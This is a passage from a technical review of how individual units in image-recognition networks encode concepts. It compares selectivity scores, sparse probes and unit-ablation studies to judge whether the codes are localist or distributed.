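- share that are not monarchs: 57,600 / 58,700 ≈ 98%

Nearly all of the reported figure is due to how rare monarchs are. The unit would have to exclude 99.8% of all other images to bring the share down to 50%. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem, since most positive results come from healthy people even when the test is fairly good.

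The paper defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-monarch images that exceed the threshold, which is 8% in this example, but the figures it reports are the share of above-threshold images that are not monarchs. Both measures are legitimate for different purposes. If the next layer labelled an image a monarch whenever this unit exceeded the threshold, those labels would nearly always be wrong. The unit is still valuable as one piece of evidence among many, because an image above the threshold is about 11 times as likely to show a monarch as an image picked at random.

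The airplane unit in VGG-16 would score just as badly by this measure. If its recall and specificity are both 85.6%, and airliners and warplanes are 2 of 1,000 equally common categories, about 99% of the images that activate it above its threshold show something other than an airplane.

### Parts, textures and broader categories

Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Their 100,000 test images included 300 of buses, from three ImageNet categories. In an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. The best bus unit in the VGG-16 trained on scenes had 53, and none of the units they tested reached 60.

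They conclude that these units aren't object detectors, but the scores support only the narrower claim that no hidden unit they examined comes close to separating one ImageNet category from all the others. A unit might detect something real that isn't an ImageNet category, and a score based on those categories would then understate its selectivity.

ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, for instance. If a unit's top 60 images all showed dogs, spread evenly over 20 breeds, its best precision for a single category would be 3/60, or 0.05. A worker in the 2014 study would have typed "dog" and given the same unit a precision of 1. A unit for orange and black wings would do well on monarchs, but it would miss those with closed wings or an unusual background and respond to other orange and black patterns. Gale and colleagues accept a similar account of unit 1199, which they say responds to unknown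 features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories.

In that case fc6 has a distributed code for monarchs, and unit 1199 contributes a feature to it. The unit might even be a localist code for that feature, but testing this requires a label for the feature. Network Dissection partly solves this problem by including labels for parts, materials and textures, though a bigger vocabulary also makes it easier to find some concept that fits.

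### Why recurrent networks may be different

Gale and colleagues found no localist units. Bowers and colleagues did find them in recurrent networks that had to recall a series of words, but not in those that learned letters or words one at a time.

Bowers's explanation is that such units prevent ghost items, a problem also called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square beside a blue circle activates all four, and so does a blue square beside a red circle, so the network can't tell the two scenes apart unless it also has a separate unit for "red square". *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* describes the same problem in models of the visual system, where features of different objects join into false combinations.

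Superposition, the sharing of units between features that Olah and colleagues described in the car circuit, concerns how many features a layer can represent in total. The superposition catastrophe is different despite its name, and concerns how many features the layer can keep apart at the same moment. Features can share units safely only if they are rarely active together, so if Bowers is right, tasks that require a network to represent many things at once should discourage sharing.

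There are reasons to doubt his explanation. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the recurrent networks were tiny compared with AlexNet, and that size alone might account for the difference. They also cite reports of highly selective units in networks that generate images, where they think the catastrophe doesn't arise. In one layer of a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found 19 units that matched whole objects and 41 that matched parts.

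Scene-trained CNNs may have object units simply because objects are useful for recognising scenes, so their larger number of detectors doesn't clearly favour Bowers. A kitchen does contain many objects at once, but a convolutional layer already keeps objects in different places apart.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned from the units to the formulas. They compared 18 scores for how well a short description, such as "pets", fits a unit's activations. One of their examples has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the first three:

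| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here precision is the share of activating images that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names.) For a unit that responds to pets, the description "animal" is too broad but has the same precision as "pet", and "dog" is too narrow but has the same recall. Of the three scores, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both alternatives.

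They turned this into two tests. One removes a random half of the correct labels, making the description too narrow. The other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, making it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

Only five scores clearly passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding wrong labels never lowered precision over the strongest images, the score used in the 2014 study. Removing correct labels often failed to lower the difference between mean activations, which is the numerator of the CCMAS formula. A rescaled version of informedness failed in the same way.

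The main cause is again rarity. Suppose a unit responds to exactly 1,000 dogs among 100,000 images, and its label covers only 500 of those dogs. Recall is still 1 and specificity is 99,000/99,500, so informedness drops only from 1 to 0.995, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. A description that covers just one of a polysemantic unit's meanings is too narrow in the same way, so informedness could give a unit that responds to both cats and cars a nearly perfect score as a cat unit.

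Oikarinen and colleagues also scored many descriptions of units whose meaning they already knew, mostly output units, and checked whether the correct description scored highest. Correlation got 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that measures such as correlation do better because they use the full range of activations rather than a cut-off. However, each output unit is designed to represent a single concept, so this ranking may not hold for hidden units.

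IoU, the score used in Network Dissection, is one of the better ways to choose between descriptions of a unit. But the tests don't establish how high it should be before a unit counts as a detector, so Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 remains arbitrary.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures that neuroscientists use to find face-selective cells to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first measure is a ratio much like CCMAS, and it requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The second, d′, measures the difference between the average responses relative to how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests.

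When each position in a channel was scored separately, the ratio classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective, and the other measures classed no more than 3%. When whole channels were scored, d′ classed the most as face-selective, at up to 35%. None of the measures agreed well with a ranking of channels by how much silencing them hurt face recognition. The ratio came closest, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29.

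For each of the four measures, Lado and Dobs trained a linear classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activations of 96 channels selected by that measure. Accuracy was about the same for all four sets of channels. They didn't test 96 randomly chosen channels, so almost any set of that size might have done as well.

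## How many units are needed to read out a concept

Selectivity scores rate each unit on its own. Researchers can also test for a localist code by training a simple classifier on one of a layer's units, then on two, five or fifty, and measuring how its accuracy grows. A classifier for cats should do nearly as well with one unit as with the whole layer if the code is localist, but should need many units if it is distributed.

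The classifier, usually called a probe, is nearly always linear, like the decoders in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. A probe limited to k units has at most k nonzero weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts that neuroscientists used linear decoders on brains before anyone applied them to artificial networks. Researchers who study language models call probing with few units sparse probing.

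### How weak units add up

Suppose half the images in a set show a dog, and a unit's activation averages 5.8 on those images and 5.0 on the rest. Within each group, the activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing "dog" whenever the activation exceeds 5.4 is correct for 66% of images, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Now add up ten such units that vary independently of one another. The averages become 58 and 50, so the gap is ten times as large. But the standard deviation grows only by the square root of ten, to about 3.2, because the units' errors partly cancel. Guessing "dog" above 54 is now right 90% of the time. For n units,

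accuracy = Φ(0.4 · √n)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle.

The independence matters. If the ten units were exact copies, they would make the same errors, and adding them up would gain nothing:

| Units | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 79% | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 66% |
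| 40 | 99% | 80% | 66% |

A curve that flattens early could therefore mean that only a few units carry the concept, or that many units carry it and largely duplicate one another.

### Object classes in AlexNet

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for grandmother cells among the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5. They defined a grandmother cell for cats, for example, as a unit that fires strongly for all cats and for nothing else. They used PASCAL, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, and cropped out each object to reduce the influence of the background. They ranked the images by each unit's activation and scored the unit by average precision, which for cats is the mean of the precision at each cat in the ranking. A unit with a score of 1 would pass Gale and colleagues' strict test.

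One study found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best units could detect a modest share of the correct images only by also responding to many incorrect ones.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. These are the numbers of units that some of the classes needed:

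| Class | For 50% of the full score | For 90% of the full score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| television | 2 | 25 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| cow | 15 | 100 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median class needed 40 units to reach 90%. Even the cat class, which has one of the clearest single units, needed 20. So the layer seems to have a few strong units for some classes plus many weaker ones, and for cows and sofas it has little besides the weaker ones.

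The person result is weaker evidence for single-unit coding than it seems. A unit that responds at random gets an average precision equal to the class's share of the objects. People are by far the most common class in PASCAL, so chance performance for that class is already part of the way to the 50% mark.

The other numbers may be too high, because the units with the largest weights in the full classifier aren't necessarily the best small set. A unit can also have a large weight without responding to the class. In the earlier example of striped and plain images, the probe uses unit 2 only to subtract something irrelevant from unit 1. So the number of units in a read-out can differ from the number that detect the concept.

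Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful units for each class and found little overlap between the lists, except for related classes. They take this as further evidence of a distributed code, but it is weak evidence either way. The 20 lists draw on only 256 units, so the average unit must appear on about four of them. The average overlap between two lists therefore can't fall below about 15%, and random lists would overlap by 19.5% on average.

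A more informative experiment replaced every activation above zero with 1. Average precision for classifying whole photographs fell only from 65.6% to 60.8% with conv5 and from 74.1% to 73.7% with fc7. A linear classifier can apparently get most of the information it uses from which units are active. Only about 28% of conv5 activations are above zero, so this on-off code is also fairly sparse.

### Learned combinations against the best single unit

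Twenty classes are few compared with everything a layer might represent. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, repeated the comparison for 1,189 of the concepts in Broden, the labelled dataset from Network Dissection. For each concept they trained two probes on AlexNet's units (which they call filters). One classified whole images by whether they contained the concept, using each unit's average activation. The other marked the concept's pixels:

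M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit k exceeds its threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, wₖ is the learned weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The probe marks a pixel if this value is above one half. As in Network Dissection, each unit exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions. Only 682 of the concepts have the pixel labels this task requires.

On average, the learned combinations beat the best single unit in every layer and on both tasks. For some colours the gain was fourfold. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of concepts when marking pixels and 88.1% when classifying images.

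Those percentages are less informative than they seem, because a probe with free weights can always copy the best single unit by setting its other weights to zero, so it should never do worse on the training images. Where the probe did do worse on new images, Fong and Vedaldi mostly attributed this to concepts with very few examples, which led to overfitting, and to very small objects, which made training unstable.

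The size of the gain is better evidence, though some of the gain in marking pixels probably comes from the threshold. A single unit can mark only 0.5% of all positions, however well it matches the concept, while 20 units together can mark up to 10%. The higher limit would help most with things that fill large areas, such as colours. The threshold can't explain the gain in classifying images, because the probe didn't use one there.

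In conv5, the number of units at which performance levelled off depended on the task and the kind of concept. For marking pixels, it was about 8 for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classifying images, most kinds of concept needed up to 50, but scenes needed only about 15. Later work has adopted the figure of 16 for objects. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes a 16-unit version of Net2Vec among its baselines.

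For 82% of the pixel-labelled concepts in conv5, a unit's weight in the combination correlated significantly with how well that unit alone matched the concept. Most concepts therefore seem to draw on several units that each partly match them.

The same unit was often the best single unit for several concepts. In the pixel task, about 15% of the units in conv1 were the best for at least 20 concepts. But this version of AlexNet has only 64 units in conv1, so with 682 concepts the average unit has to be the best for more than ten. Sharing is more informative in conv5, where unit 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, though it could also count as a localist unit for farm-animal torsos.

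Training affects how widely concepts are spread across units. In networks trained with labels, combinations of units did two to four times as well as single units. In AlexNets trained without labels, for instance by predicting sound or tracking objects in video, they did five or six times as well. Fong and Vedaldi infer that networks trained without labels encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way, which fits Network Dissection's finding that such networks have few object detectors.

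### Recognising faces from a handful of units

Agrawal and colleagues chose the most useful units, as did Fong and Vedaldi. In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (2021), Parde, Colón and colleagues instead picked units at random. Their CNN had learned to recognise faces from 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They removed its output layer and studied the 512 units below it, using 22,248 new images of 3,531 people.

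To test identification, they measured how similar the activations were for about 31 million pairs of images. Their score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a pair showing the same person comes out more similar than a pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5. With all 512 units the AUC was close to 1, with four random units it was 0.80, and with two it was 0.72. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) report 0.95 for 16 units in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, an earlier version of the paper. The choice of units made little difference.

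Parde and colleagues correlated every pair of units across the images and found that 95% of the correlations were below 0.17 in absolute value, so the units aren't near copies and each supplies different evidence. The scores also grow as expected for independent units. Starting from 0.72 with two units, the square-root rule predicts 0.80 with four and 0.95 with sixteen, which match the measured scores.

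An AUC of 0.95 is still far from enough to identify a person reliably. In a search for one person among photographs of 3,531 people, about 5% of the others, or roughly 175 people, would look more similar than the right one. Sixteen units carry a lot of information about identity, but the network needs more to reach its near-perfect performance.

Parde and colleagues next asked how much of the variation in each unit's activation comes from differences between people, between genders and between viewpoints (how far the head is turned):

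| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of a unit's variation | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units with a statistically significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Read-out from all 512 units | AUC near 1 | 91.1% correct | off by 7.35° on average |

The identity figure isn't quite comparable with the other two. With 3,531 people and about six images of each, random numbers would give a share of about 16%. Identity also includes everything that stays the same across a person's photographs, including gender. Still, 69% is far above 16%, and even the lowest unit reached 66%.

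Gender is an example of weak units adding up. If activations follow a bell curve, a unit with 0.45% of its variation due to gender predicts gender correctly for about 53% of faces. By the square-root rule, 512 such units would be about 94% accurate if they were independent, and the measured accuracy is 91.1%. A researcher who examined the units one by one would probably conclude that the layer had discarded information about gender. Viewpoint is spread even more thinly, and predictions from 32 random units were no better than chance.

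The same 512 units together carry identity, gender and viewpoint. Individually, every unit is informative about identity, but hardly any are informative about gender or viewpoint. Parde and colleagues say that the labels "sparse" and "distributed" make sense only for a particular attribute.

They then replaced the unit axes with principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Different components carried different attributes, with identity mostly in the first 150, gender mostly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Each unit's direction was about equally similar to all three groups of components, so each unit mixes all three attributes. A second face-recognition network gave the same results.

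Parde and colleagues conclude from this that meaning lies in directions of the whole space and that a single unit can't be interpreted alone. They argue that training rewards the network for separating people, and that any set of perpendicular axes would do that equally well, so there is no reason for the units to line up with anything a person could name.

That argument suits this layer better than most, because the similarity measure they used gives the same result however the axes are rotated, so the test doesn't favour the unit axes over any others. In AlexNet's conv5, by contrast, Bau and colleagues' random rotation showed that the unit axes aren't arbitrary. Parde and colleagues also tested only three attributes, so a unit might still track another, such as the shape of the nose.

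*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes a subset of identity-selective units in another face-recognition network. These units could also distinguish new faces. This needn't contradict Parde and colleagues, because if all units separate people to some degree, any cut-off will pick out a subset that does so best.

One direction is not always enough either. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), raising the F1-score for "tench" from 0.45 to 0.77 required five directions from sparse autoencoders.

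### Information the network may not use

Like any decoder, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Viewpoint is a likely example. The face network's task was to identify people regardless of head angle, yet a probe could recover that angle to within about seven degrees. Ablation experiments have also found units that linear probes rank highly but whose removal has little effect on the network.

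With enough units, a probe can find a direction that has little to do with the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 of Broden's objects on a late block of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each. The block has 2,048 channels, and with more channels than images, some weighted sum of them will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on new images rules out pure chance, but a probe for "boat" could achieve this by detecting water.

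High accuracy from a few units does not prove a localist code either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used sparse probes on language models for tasks such as detecting a particular pair of adjacent words. Probes on the models' neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, although according to the study no neuron was dedicated to such a pair.

### Many subsets that work

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained probes on random subsets of the last hidden layer in networks trained on ImageNet. This is the share of units they could discard and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy on a new task:

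| Network (units in the layer) | CIFAR10, 10 categories | CIFAR100, 100 categories | Flowers, 102 categories | Pets, 37 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 (4,096) | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Most random subsets of a layer's units can be enough to read out a category even if the code is localist, with single units carrying the category. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units contained 100 near-copies of a perfect cat detector. A random set of 50 units would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, so nearly every subset would succeed. To distinguish this kind of redundancy from a distributed code, researchers have to test units individually and measure how strongly they correlate, as Parde and colleagues did.

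*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) ranked the units in each block of a vision transformer by how well each one separated one of 100 classes from the rest. In the early blocks of the unpruned network, the best unit had an average AUC of 0.78 and the best eight together had 0.88. Eight independent units as good as the first would have reached about 0.99, so the other seven were weaker, overlapped with the first, or both.

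A probe on a whole layer reveals even less about what each unit contributes. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small CNNs to recognise handwritten digits. In half of the networks, an extra term in the training objective pushed hidden units to specialise in one digit each, while units in the others responded in a graded way to several digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly, and standard measures of how similarly two networks represent the same images did not distinguish them. A probe limited to one or two units per digit probably would, because it should be much more accurate when those units are specialised.

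## Removing units and training with or against selectivity

Researchers silence a unit and test the network again to learn whether the network needs that unit, which probes can't show. Neuroscientists learn about brain areas from lesions in much the same way, but damage to a CNN is exact and reversible, and researchers can repeat it for every unit.

The first large studies seemed to contradict each other. One concluded that highly selective units matter no more than others, and another found that removing a single selective unit could ruin a network's ability to recognize a category. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured the damage.

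### Ways to silence a unit

Researchers silence a unit by fixing its output at the same value for every image, usually zero or the unit's average over many images. For example, if a unit outputs 10 for lighthouses, which make up 10% of the images, and 0 for everything else, its average is 1. Fixing the output at zero changes it only for lighthouse images, while fixing it at 1 lowers it by 9 for those images and raises it by 1 for all the others.

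Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. As they silenced more and more channels, setting them to their average did considerably more damage than setting them to zero. The lighthouse example suggests that this is because units with a ReLU often output zero, so the next layer has learned to handle that value, while a unit may hardly ever output its average.

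Other researchers prefer the average because they consider it more natural. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, replaces activations with their mean for this reason. The more natural value probably depends on how often the unit is inactive.

The results of removing units also depend heavily on whether researchers remove one unit or many, and on whether they measure accuracy over all categories or for each category separately.

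### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues first used ablation to study memorisation. They shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them. After training, they silenced units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. They tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

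Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. In the two smaller networks, adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect, so the fragility wasn't limited to directions that match single units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect something the network needs.

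The pattern also appeared in networks trained without false labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

Dropout silences a random share of the units at each training step, which should force a network to spread its information across many units. It protected memorising networks against ablation only up to the share of units it had silenced in training. A network could achieve this by making just enough copies of the information it needs. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made CNNs more robust to ablation. It also made individual channels less selective for one class but increased the total information they carried about classes.

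### Selective units and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues then silenced units one at a time and compared the increase in error with each unit's class selectivity, measured by CCMAS. In the digit network the correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing more selective channels tended to increase error less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

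Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may not be necessary for good performance and might even be harmful, and that methods such as activation maximisation may therefore mislead. Gale and colleagues showed that CCMAS is a poor measure of selectivity, but Morcos and colleagues found similar results with mutual information, which is also high for units that are informative about several classes. They acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features, so a unit that responded only to fur might have counted as unselective.

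### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of the damage. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they silenced a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

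These numbers are compatible because, with equally many test images per class, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. With 1,000 balanced classes, a lesion that reduces accuracy on one class to zero and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For the bed unit, the two most affected classes contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, which is half of the overall drop.

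Overall accuracy therefore makes specialised units look unimportant when there are many classes. Here are two invented units:

| Effect of removing the unit | Overall loss with 1,000 classes | Overall loss with 10 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One class loses 50 points | 0.05 points | 5 points |
| Every class loses 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

The second unit looks 20 times as important as the first with 1,000 classes, but only a fifth as important with ten. So the arithmetic can explain the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues, but not their results for digits and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. Redundancy between units is a more likely explanation for those.

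In a single network, Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the worst-affected class. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

That last figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the largest of 365 changes, each measured on only 200 images, and some will be large by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from how well a unit matched labelled concepts, which class its removal would hurt most. They trained it on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38.7% of units, compared with less than 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

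The total size of a unit's weights also predicted how much removing the unit would hurt performance, both overall and for the worst-affected class. The size of a single weight seems to be a much poorer predictor of the effect of removing that connection. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual connections from image classifiers. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the most important 10%, compared with 10% expected by chance. However, removing one connection may change very few answers, so their ranking of importance could be quite noisy.

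Training affects how much the damage from removing a unit is concentrated in particular classes. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to whole conv5 channels, accuracy fell by 2 points, but removing any one channel hurt individual classes much less. The units in conv4 also became more specialised, apparently to compensate.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16, without retraining it. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on that class in the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups on other images. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

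| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The first column is balanced accuracy, which understates the damage. If the network's ordinary answer decides each case, the network correctly rejects nearly all other scenes, so 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%.

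The ski resort class is typical. On average over the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units reduced it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that the network depends on these units, but it doesn't make the code for ski resorts localist. With 20 units for each of 365 classes and only 512 units in total, the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. The network recognises a ski resort from a small set of units that it also uses for other scenes, which is a distributed code for the class. Some of those units could still be localist for snow or trees. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a labelled concept tend to be important to many classes.

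Researchers have also removed and switched on units in networks that generate pictures, where the effect of a unit is visible in the output. In a network that draws churches, removing 20 units linked to trees erased more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 units linked to doors added a door where a building could have one, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on what the network is drawing in that part of the picture.

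### Training with a penalty or reward for selectivity

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, not whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made selectivity part of the training objective:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

They measured each channel's selectivity by the CCMAS formula and averaged it within each convolutional layer, then across layers. A negative α in the loss penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

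These are the results of penalising selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced to two-fifths | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced to a twentieth | fell by about 2 points |
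| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced to a tenth | fell by about 1 point |

A unit with a score of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its best class as it does on average to the others. At 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6, and at 0.12 it is about 1.3. So the ResNet18 did as well as before when its units hardly preferred any class, and slightly better when their preference was at a level in between.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest reward tested. At the largest, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. At a setting that already clearly reduced accuracy, most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs, so they hadn't become selective by becoming inactive. Accuracy may fall because units that stand for single classes leave less capacity for features that several classes share, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

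A network could avoid the penalty and still be class-selective if its selective directions moved away from the unit axes, like the direction that separated striped from plain images when neither unit could. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most selective direction and found that this direction also generally became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about as selective as in normal networks. So the penalty seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network, but just before the output it may partly have turned a localist-looking code into a distributed one.

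Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is little evidence of whether a normally trained network uses its selective units. A network could learn to perform well without a particular selective unit, but removing that unit from a network trained with it might still hurt performance. The bed unit and the ski resort units belong to networks that had learned to rely on them during training.

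The penalty applied only to class selectivity, so the experiment doesn't show that networks can work without units selective for features that many classes share, such as fur or wheels.

### Units that probes rank highly

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing and ablation in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units by selectivity (here the difference between the average activation for that class and for others) and by overall activity, then divided them into 16 groups of equal size, from low to high on both scales. For each group, they trained a linear probe to recognise the class, and separately set all the group's units to zero. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

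The probes did best with units that respond more to the class than to other images and with units that respond less. Removing the units that respond less had no effect on recognition of the class. Removal did the most damage when the units were both highly selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes, but the correct answer for junco birds never fell by more than 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing some other groups also harmed recognition.

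This result is probably due in part to setting the unit to zero. If a unit is already nearly inactive for pictures of bookcases, zeroing it changes almost nothing for those pictures. A probe can still use the unit's low activation to distinguish bookcases from other things. Setting the unit to its average instead would have raised its activation for bookcases and might have done more damage.

Hayne and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how much networks rely on units that are silent for a class. Their main finding, that good read-out from a group of units doesn't predict how much performance will drop without them, still holds for removal in the usual sense. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) offers related evidence from a vision transformer. Ablating directions learned from contributions to the output had more class-specific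 effects than ablating directions learned from activations.

### Face, body, scene and word units

Some areas of the human brain respond preferentially to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to one of these areas can selectively impair recognition of its preferred category. Some neuroscientists regard these areas as separate modules. Others argue for a distributed code, because researchers can decode information about many categories from all over the visual cortex.

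In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for similar specialisation in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, so nothing in its training identified faces or words as categories. The network was trained to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar activations, while making the numbers in its output as independent of one another as possible.

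To find selective units, they borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and ran a statistical test on each unit. In layer fc6, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% of the units were selective, but their preferences were weaker and, unlike those of the trained units, didn't carry over to a second set of pictures.

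Prince and colleagues then set all the face-selective units in the network to zero, and separately did the same for the body, scene and word units. Because the network had no category labels, they first trained a read-out from its last hidden layer to the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They encouraged the read-out to use few connections, though the results also held for an ordinary read-out. Each time they removed a group of units, they recorded the change in accuracy for each category.

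On average, the changes after one lesion were almost uncorrelated with those after another (0.02). For the face and scene lesions, the correlation was −0.21, so categories that suffered more from one tended to suffer less from the other. In its summary, *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* (2024) reports that the face lesion particularly impaired dog breeds and other categories that depend on facial features. The scene lesion impaired places and large objects.

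The correlation between two lesions' patterns of loss doesn't depend on the average loss. If one lesion lowered performance on every category by about 30 points and another by about 5, the two patterns could still be uncorrelated. The result therefore shows that the lesions have different effects, but not that each lesion spares everything outside its domain. The lesions also removed whole groups of units, so a face group could be a specialised module and still use a distributed code within it for individual faces or dog breeds.

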